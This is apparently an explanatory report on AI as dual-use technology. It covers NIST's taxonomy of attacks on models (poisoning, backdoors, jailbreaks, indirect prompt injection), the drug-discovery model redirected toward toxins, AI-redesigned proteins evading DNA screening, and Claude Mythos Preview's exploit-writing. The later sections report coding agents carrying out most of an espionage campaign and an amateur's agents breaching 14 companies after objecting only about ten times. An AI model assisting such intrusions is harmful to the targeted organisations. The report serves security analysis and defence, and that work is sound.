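# The dual-use character of AI and the security risks it brings

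## What dual-use means and how conventional software is secured

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Export-control officials use the term for goods that a factory or laboratory buys for ordinary reasons but that a weapons programme could also use. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits this description. For example, a program that picks out vehicles in satellite photographs can count cars outside a supermarket or tanks in a field without modification. Securing AI is a separate problem. Engineers have developed methods for protecting software over decades, on the assumption that somebody wrote it. But a computer derives a modern AI system's behaviour from data, rather than engineers writing it line by line.

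### Two senses of the word

The law mostly defines dual-use goods by listing them. Many of these lists derive from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise, according to *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank CFG. Exporters need a licence to sell a listed item abroad. The Wassenaar list includes lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon to make chips that can end up in a washing machine or a missile's guidance system.

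The wider sense of "dual-use" does not require a military application. CFG notes that US rules on pathogen research use the term for work that could affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. For example, if a laboratory works out which mutations let an animal virus spread between people, health agencies can watch for those mutations in the wild, but someone who wanted to start an epidemic could add them to a virus.

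Discussions of AI mix the two senses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in 2025, applied the label to general-purpose models that might help with biological weapons, attacks on software or deception of the public, or that might copy themselves. A private criminal could do much of that, so the order used a legal term in its wider sense. The European Union's AI Act covers some of the same dangers but does not call models dual-use. CFG interprets the Wassenaar and EU controls as excluding software that is "generally available to the public". A model that anyone can download may therefore be dual-use in the wider sense but not the legal one.

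### How a flaw in ordinary software gets repaired

In conventional software, a person writes the rules. A programmer who wants a cash machine to refuse overdrafts writes a line that compares the withdrawal with the balance, and anyone who knows the programming language can read that line and see what the machine will do. A vulnerability is a place where the program departs from the rules its makers intended in a way an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using that vulnerability.

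Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2014, was in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection was still open, OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. The code didn't check the stated length against the real one, so an attacker could send a single byte, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive the byte along with nearly 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys.

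The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2014-0160. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that the non-profit organisation MITRE runs with US government money. The number lets vendors and administrators in different countries confirm that they mean the same flaw. OpenSSL's developers released a patch that added a few lines of code to compare the message's stated length with its real length and drop the message if the two disagreed. Anyone could test the repair by sending the malicious message again to see whether the server ignored it or still leaked memory.

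In practice, a patch protects only the people who install it, and Hamin, Lin and Herr (2024) observe in *AI in cyber and software security* that many organisations install patches late because they lack resources or neglect the task. It is cheaper to find flaws before the code ships. To do this, programmers use static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, and fuzzing, which feeds a running program large amounts of unusual input to see what makes it fail. Attackers use the same tools to find flaws and write exploits for them, so the search for vulnerabilities was dual-use in the wider sense long before AI was involved.

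Security engineers classify the damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality, which Heartbleed compromised, means that only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means that nobody changes data, or how a system works, without permission. A thief who edits a bank balance violates it. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and ransomware that locks a hospital out of its records takes it away.

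*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies these ideas to AI. It defines a secure AI system as one that keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability under deliberate attack. To show why "deliberate" matters, it gives the example of Alice, who sends Bob a message over a noisy line with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If noise garbles the message, the checksum Bob computes will not match Alice's, and he knows something went wrong. The checksum does nothing against Eve, who rewrites the message and computes a new checksum to go with it. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key. Many ordinary tests of AI systems have the same limitation as the checksum, because they measure how a model handles typical inputs, which are not the ones an attacker would choose.

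### How a model is made, and who can reach it

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, its weights, that a computer has learned from data. Take a spam filter. Its makers collect n messages x₁ to xₙ and give each a label y that marks it as spam or not. The filter is a formula f with adjustable weights w. A loss function ℓ yields a high number when the filter's answer is far from the label, and training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

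L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The computer starts with random weights. It works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower L, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. It repeats this many thousands of times, without anyone writing a rule about spam.

Language models are trained the same way. The label is the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text, so any text can be used, and developers need a great deal of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. After this first stage, called pre-training, the model can continue a text but hasn't been taught how to behave towards users. Developers then fine-tune it, first on sample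 answers that people have written and then on people's judgements of which answer is better. Much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests happens in these later steps.

Developers then deploy the model. Some publish the weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let users query it over the internet. Companies that build applications on a model may give it standing instructions (a system prompt), a store of documents to consult, or tools that turn it into an agent, able to act on other systems over many steps.

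An attacker can get in at each of these points. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to plant content in the training data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. During training, a developer who starts from someone else's model inherits any behaviour its maker hid there, and researchers have found that hidden behaviours can survive both fine-tuning and safety training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the model's refusals by training it a little more. Once a model is in service, any customer can send it hostile input, and an outsider without an account can put hostile text in a web page or email that the model will later read.

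### Why the patching routine does not carry over

NIST's guidance for organisations, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), describes AI behaviour and vulnerabilities as more "contextual, dynamic, opaque, and harder to predict" than those of other computer systems. It adds that some vulnerabilities are inherent in the model or its training data.

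Part of the trouble is that nobody can fully specify what a model should do. If engineers could write rules for which arrangements of pixels make up a stop sign, they would program those rules and skip the training. Instead, they measure the share of test examples the model gets right. A model that gets 99 per cent right may be working as well as its makers hoped, and the remaining 1 per cent contains no single mistake that could be catalogued under its own number, as Heartbleed was. Conventional programs rarely have a complete specification either, but everyone who saw Heartbleed agreed at once that a server should not leak its memory. With a model, people can disagree about whether a wrong answer is a flaw or just an error.

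An engineer also cannot read a model's logic from its weights. A large model's file holds billions of numbers, and no single one can be corrected like a faulty line of code. Engineers usually repair a model by training it further or putting a filter around it, and further training can change behaviour that nobody checked. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems tuned only for accuracy tend to withstand attack poorly, and that tuning systems to withstand attack may make them less accurate.

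A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An attack that fails nine times may therefore work on the tenth, and one clean test after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. The variation also makes investigation harder. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that responders struggle to reproduce incidents, a difficulty that emerged from a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST staff's conclusion that response routines from conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when people apply them to AI.

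A model also depends on outside data, both in training and in use. No one can read trillions of training tokens to check for planted text. The publisher of a dataset can issue cryptographic fingerprints of its pages, so that a developer who downloads them later can tell whether someone has swapped the content. But fingerprints can't reveal a page that was malicious from the start. In use, a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this.

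They also point to a lack of proof. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, and no such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may undo them. (AI systems run on ordinary servers with ordinary bugs as well, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to the older catalogues.)

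### The attacks in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants to break. They use availability and integrity in the usual senses. Where security engineers would speak of confidentiality they write "privacy", which for them covers theft of the model's own details as well as leaks of its training data. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add a fourth aim, misuse: the attacker wants the model to do something that its owner has tried to prevent. The main classes of attack are these:

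- In evasion, the attacker alters an input slightly to make an adversarial example, one that the model gets wrong.
- In data poisoning, the attacker plants or changes training material, to make the model worse in general or to make it fail on a few chosen targets.
- In backdoor poisoning, the attacker teaches the model a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.
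- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the weights directly, for instance by offering a doctored model for others to build on.
- In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends queries that take so much computation that other users have to wait.
- In model extraction, the attacker questions a model to learn about its design or weights, often as a step towards another attack.
- In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data.
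- In property inference, the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive trait.
- In data reconstruction or extraction, the attacker recovers the content of the training data itself.
- In a direct prompting attack, the user words a request so as to get round the model's restrictions (a jailbreak) or to make it reveal its system prompt.
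- In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, and the victim is often the model's own user.

How much the attacker knows matters for all of them. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Some attacks developed on a published model also work against closed ones, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of attacker.

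The 2025 edition covers agents only briefly. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor that focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

### Three relations between AI and security

Megas and colleagues wrote the Cyber AI Profile for a different readership, namely any organisation that uses AI or expects to face attackers who use it. The profile adds to NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework and is still a draft. NIST published the preliminary version on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, shows the status "Reviewing Comments" and no final version. The "SI" in the new name stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for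 AI agent identity and authorization* explains.

Megas and colleagues give each relation a keyword. Secure concerns protecting AI models, their data and suppliers, and the systems they connect to, whether the AI balances a power grid or takes restaurant orders. Defend concerns using AI for protection, for example to pick out the real threats among the many alerts a security team receives. These tools are AI systems too, so somebody has to secure them. Thwart concerns attackers' use of AI. Megas and colleagues expect it to make attacks faster, more numerous and possible for people with less skill, and they think many of these attacks will go unnoticed until defenders understand them better. The same model can fall under both Defend and Thwart, because a company can use it to find exploitable flaws in its own code and an attacker can use it to find the same flaws.

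## A drug-discovery model made to design poisons

A small drug company provided an early example of one model serving opposite purposes. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference every two years on new science that might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The firm, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Its scientists had never thought about such misuse. They worked almost entirely on computers and assumed chemical security was for other people to handle.

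Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try it with the company's generator, a model that proposes new molecules. The generator was normally steered away from molecules likely to be poisonous. They reversed that preference and left it running overnight. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they had set. The team recognised several known chemical-warfare agents among them, which had not been in the training data, and the software rated many of the unfamiliar molecules as more toxic. The model ran on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". He and Ekins published a short account, "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug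 discovery", in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

### A score with one sign changed

A generator of this kind relies on other models that predict what a molecule would do. For a proposed molecule m, one of them estimates the activity A(m), meaning how strongly m would act on a chosen target in the body, and another estimates the toxicity T(m). Stripped of all detail, the score for an ordinary drug search is

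S(m) = A(m) − T(m)

and the score in the experiment was

S(m) = A(m) + T(m)

In a typical design, the generator proposes a batch of molecules, the predictors score them, and the program adjusts the generator to make molecules resembling the high scorers more likely in the next batch. Suppose, on scales from 0 to 1, one molecule has an activity of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.1, and a second has an activity of 0.7 and a toxicity of 0.9. The ordinary score, activity minus toxicity, is 0.7 for the first and −0.2 for the second, so the search moves towards the first. With the sign on toxicity changed, the scores are 0.9 and 1.6, and the search moves towards the second. This change doesn't require retraining the predictors or adding any chemistry. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026), a review of AI methods for cancer drugs, notes more generally that generative methods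 work equally well whichever sign the objective has.

The company could hardly have left out the toxicity predictor. To subtract T(m), the program needs an estimate of it for every molecule the generator might propose, including molecules no chemist has made, so a list of known poisons would not be enough. This safety feature in effect ranks molecules from harmless to deadly, and a user can search for either extreme. A more accurate predictor keeps more poisons out of a drug search but also makes a search for poisons more effective, as Urbina and his co-authors acknowledged. A developer could do without the predictor by allowing only close relatives of medicines already known to be safe, but that would rule out most of the new molecules the generator was built to find.

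Even the activity term is ambiguous. Urbina told Scientific American that the company had earlier used the same software to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as a nerve agent does, because such drugs can help people with neurodegenerative diseases. Everything the experiment needed was already in place for medical reasons, and the only new ingredient was the objective. That makes the model dual-use in the wider sense, and it's hard to see what a developer could remove from it to leave only the medical use. (Much the same is true of models that find flaws in software.)

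### From a candidate to a weapon

To turn any of the 40,000 structures into a weapon, somebody would still have to make the molecule, test whether it is as poisonous as the software predicted, and find a way to deliver it. Urbina and his co-authors wrote that they had not checked whether anyone could make the molecules, had not looked for ways to do so, and had made none. They added that causing significant harm still takes some expertise in chemistry or toxicology, although they thought machine learning dramatically reduced how much was needed. They were more worried about manufacture than some of their critics were. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes their view that commercial chemical synthesis is "poorly regulated", with few checks on new and extremely toxic substances.

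The toxicity figures are also uncertain. The new molecules differed considerably from the toxicity model's training data, and predictions tend to be less reliable the more a molecule differs from that data. The known agents in the output suggest that the model had learned something general about toxicity, but they don't show that the thousands of similar, untested molecules are toxic. Stańczak and Niazi also read the experiment as showing how easily somebody can redirect a generator, but not how toxic the proposed structures are.

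Other critics doubted that the experiment mattered much in practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought new regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology really helps to develop weapons. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to the article, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical agents an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already has enough such agents. States developed chemical weapons long before machine learning, so a shortage of candidate molecules is probably not what holds would-be attackers back.

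Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, disagreed in the same magazine article, saying that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up the making of lethal weapons. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, says that the need for specialised equipment, regulated reagents and hands-on expertise currently limits misuse, but warns that AI models are gradually overcoming these obstacles. The objection accurately describes what the company did in 2021, but it is weaker as a forecast because it depends on the later steps staying difficult.

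Ekins and Urbina became uneasy about their results and stopped without narrowing the list down or testing anything. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe of Emory University endorsed that decision. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides from a later talk, Ekins recounts that Spiez Laboratory reviewed the article before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers cut more details after the team had already censored the text. The published version recommended that developers keep such models behind an interface they control, possibly with a waiting list, and that scientists have a hotline for reporting misuse. In the slides, Ekins credits the article with getting more people to engage with dual use, but he asks whether the work should have happened at all.

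### Proteins that slipped past the screening

A researcher who wants to make a newly designed protein typically orders DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. The company usually screens the order first, using software that compares it with known sequences of concern, such as those of toxins and parts of viruses. Staff can look into anything the software flags. This screening relies on dangerous proteins resembling ones already listed.

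In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, set out to test that assumption. They used freely available AI design tools to rewrite a toxin's amino-acid sequence while trying to keep its shape, and potentially its function. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to changing the words of a sentence while keeping its meaning. Virtually all of the rewritten sequences passed companies' screening software, according to The Tech (2025). Horvitz and Wittmann took a paper about the work to a workshop at the University of Washington, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

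Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues waited two years to publish the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which appeared in *Science* in October 2025. By then the team included people from DNA-synthesis companies and from firms that make the screening software. Working entirely on computers, they had generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and run the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the programs flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned ones.

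The number of variants missed depended heavily on the screening program. An Ars Technica article, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, reports that before any repair, two of the four programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most variants through. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, gives a detection rate of about 23 per cent for one program. The makers of three programs then updated them, and Ticong reports that the average detection rate afterwards was 72 per cent of all variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported an average of 97 per cent for the variants that computer measures marked as more likely to work like the original.

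The 23 and 97 per cent figures can't be read as a before and after, because the first is the result of a single program and the second is an average over four programs for a selected group of variants. The selection is reasonable, though, because a protein that has lost its shape has probably lost its function too, and would then be harmless if a screening program missed it.

The team made none of the variants, so nobody knows how many would have worked. As with the molecules, a design still had to be turned into a working substance. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, a co-author, said at a briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins was mildly reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that today's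 design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that still work but differ enough from the originals to escape the updated screening. The paper's own tests of the repaired programs, some of which needed further upgrades, supported the same conclusion.

They don't expect this to last. If design tools start producing working proteins that look nothing like natural ones, software that checks for resemblance will fail, and screeners will have to predict what a protein does from its sequence. Early versions of software for making these predictions exist, but none is ready for real orders. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2025 also called predicting dangerous synthetic proteins a significant challenge for the future.

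### Repair first, publish later

Horvitz's team took their procedure from software security. A researcher who finds a previously unknown flaw, called a "zero-day", commonly tells the software's maker in private and withholds the details until a patch is ready. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, who pointed him to the practice of computer emergency response teams, which coordinate the handling of such flaws. For ten months the team worked in confidence with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They practised red-teaming, which Horvitz describes in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* as repeatedly playing both attacker and defender to improve detection. They published only after the updated software was in wide use.

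The comparison with software works up to a point. The patch for Heartbleed removed the flaw, but the updated screening programs catch a larger share of the redesigned proteins and still miss some, and their makers will have to revise them as the design tools improve. Horvitz accepts this, and imagined screening software that receives regular patches in the background, as Windows does.

Deciding what to publish was harder. Some of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts whom the team consulted wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard.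 Researchers who want access must state their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and an endowment from Horvitz's team pays for the scheme. *Science* accepted this arrangement, which Microsoft believes is a first for a leading journal.

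Restricting the data does not restrict the design tools, many of which anyone can download. In January 2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposed tiered access to the tools, with stricter rules for riskier ones. Urbina and his co-authors had recommended something similar for chemistry four years earlier. Both proposals focus on who is using a model, which makes sense if only the objective separates a medical use from a harmful one. They can do little about copies that people already have.

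DNA suppliers can screen orders at the point where a design becomes a physical substance, but in June 2026 most of this screening was still voluntary and standards differed between suppliers, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). Ticong reported in 2025 that some suppliers did not screen at all, so the repaired software could not help there. In 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make screening mandatory in the United States. Microsoft supports the bill.

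## Claude Mythos and the search for software flaws

In spring 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude language models, had to handle thousands of software flaws at once under the rule that flaws are repaired before they are published. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser and could write working exploits for some of them. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to search and repair their own systems before comparable models became widely available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company set aside up to $100 million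 of free use for the project and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, and add that the same improvements help it both to patch flaws and to exploit them. In one test they used flaws in the Firefox browser that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had found earlier. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. (The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would also have to get past.)

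### The same work until the last step

One of the flaws, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for security, and it runs firewalls and other important equipment. The way Mythos Preview found the flaw shows how much of their work defenders and attackers share.

Attackers and defenders both have to decide where to look for flaws. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection and asked Claude Mythos to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles data arriving from the internet gets a 5. They then assigned separate copies of the model to separate files, highest ratings first, and essentially asked each copy to find a vulnerability. An attacker would choose the same files, because outsiders can attack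 code that receives their data.

Next, the model reads the code and identifies possible flaws. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived so that the sender can resend the rest. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked one end of each reported range but not the other, which was harmless by itself. The code that updated the list had a second mistake, which mattered only under a condition that looked impossible. The missing check made that condition possible because of how computers compare very large numbers.

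The model then tests a suspected flaw by running the program with the input that might trigger it. For memory errors, a standard tool reports whether the program accessed memory it should not have, so the model can discard false suspicions. A successful test of the OpenBSD flaw crashes the machine. This proves to a defender that the flaw is real, but the test is also a complete attack, since anyone who can connect to an OpenBSD machine could send the same data and crash it repeatedly.

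Both sides also need to know how serious a flaw is, so that defenders can decide what to repair first and attackers can decide what to use. Carlini and colleagues gave each report to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the flaw was real and interesting. Human experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

Attackers and defenders do the same work up to this point. A defender then writes a patch and repeats the test to check whether the machine still crashes. An attacker who only wants a crash has nothing left to do, but one who wants control of the machine usually has to build an exploit that gets around the system's other protections, which can be hard. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to exploit.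 The model also found a flaw in software that separates customers' programs on shared servers, but could not produce a working exploit. In other cases, building the exploit took very little human effort. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by the morning.

A patch can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits from only a flaw's CVE number and the identifier of the code change that fixed it. In the past, each exploit would have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Once a patch is published, attackers can therefore try to build an exploit before users install it.

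The run that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

### How far the abilities go

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, tried Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that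 a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

The network was an easy target in some respects, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not say how well it would do against good defences.

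Others doubted that the model was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested eight small or cheap models, most of which anyone can download, on code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight spotted a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder to detect. One model worked out the full chain of mistakes, but another classed the code as sound. Fort's company, AISLE, sells AI systems that find and repair flaws using models from several makers, so it benefits if customers believe that the choice of model matters little.

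*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that sceptics widely cited the result as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. The post objects to how much help the small models received. Fort had given them the faulty function, an explanation of what it did and sometimes a hint about what kind of mistake to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had started with the whole program. A model that is given the right code doesn't have to search for it. Testing only on faulty code also hides false alarms, because a model that calls all code faulty will be right every time. A reader noticed this and showed one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, which the model still called vulnerable. Fort then tested seven of the models on the repaired code. Only one recognised it as safe in all three of its runs, and three got it wrong every time.

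False alarms matter a great deal in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is faulty. A model that flags the faulty one but also flags one in ten of the sound ones will produce about 1,000 false alarms, which somebody has to check to find the real flaw.

Fort accepts that his tests show the most the small models could do in an unaided search. But he argues that any good system narrows the search before looking closely, as Anthropic's did by rating files, and that this system matters more than the model inside it. AISLE later built a simple system of this kind. Its *System Over Model* reports that small models scanning an entire codebase, without being told where to look, repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw, along with new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. So by spring 2026 cheap models could find at least some serious flaws, given a system to direct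 them and filter out their mistakes. But none of the models Fort tested, which had no tools to experiment with, came up with the method Mythos Preview had used to deliver its FreeBSD exploit. Restricting access to Mythos Preview therefore probably did more to delay the spread of exploit-writing than of flaw-finding.

### Attackers who looked like testers

Attackers were using weaker models well before April 2026. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. It described the activity two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' memo *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented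 Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation without human help. The group had posed as a security firm testing defences.

That group had a government behind it, but a case that the malware research group OALABS described in June 2026 involved one man with very little skill. He ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a server he had broken into. The server's owner knew the researchers and gave them the man's files, which contained records of more than 1,000 sessions. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that his instructions were vague and full of typing errors, and that he had also asked Claude to improve his CV, which had his real name on it. He still got into at least 14 companies. There is no sign that he made any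 money. One machine he reached held a bitcoin wallet worth roughly $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted.

The agents objected to his requests about ten times. Companies pay professional testers to break into their systems, and those testers ask for much the same work, so the agents' safeguards could not distinguish his purpose from theirs. According to SlashGear, OALABS thinks stricter refusals would hinder people trying to protect companies. The drug-discovery model posed the same difficulty.

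Anthropic has responded by checking who its users are. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to its most capable models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members into one of these tiers. (The next section covers a June 2026 export order that dealt with later Mythos models.) Identity checks have a weakness, because a thief who takes over an approved customer's installation may also get that customer's permissions. In the OALABS case, the attacker's copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer, and he kept other stolen copies in his files, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

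### Who gains more

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasoning. An exploit either works or fails, and automated tools do well with such a clear measure of success. Defenders often have no such measure. If nothing happens after a company changes its firewall, the change may have stopped an attack or there may have been no attack to stop. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each defensive step and answer for it.

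This argument is strong for running a network but weaker for finding flaws. A defender searching source code gets the same clear signal as an attacker, a crash, but on a test machine where it harms nobody. Software makers can also search code before they release it, when outsiders may not have seen it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run for this reason. They point to fuzzing, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which now protects much open-source software. They are less confident about the short run, and think attackers could gain if AI companies release such models carelessly. In pilot projects, the British government has already used advanced models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The difficulty Chismon describes applies again when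 someone has to install a patch on a system in use.

Attack figures gave some support to the optimists until the autumn. Martin reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, without a comparable rise in attacks. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck found attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. But if the share stays at 1.4 per cent while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400.

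Research on criminals also suggested that AI had changed little. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented a study of cybercrime forums from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. He said that models sold for crime had made little impact, and that most forum members who tried ordinary AI tools lacked the basic skills to use them effectively for crime. They did use them for hobby projects and for the routine administration of criminal businesses, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. But the study ended before Mythos Preview appeared, and the man in the OALABS case also lacked basic skills. He still got into companies with the help of his agents, though he apparently didn't make money from it.

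By November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was warning of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on a much larger scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The NCSC's figures for the year to August fit that explanation. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports.

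### More flaws than anyone can repair

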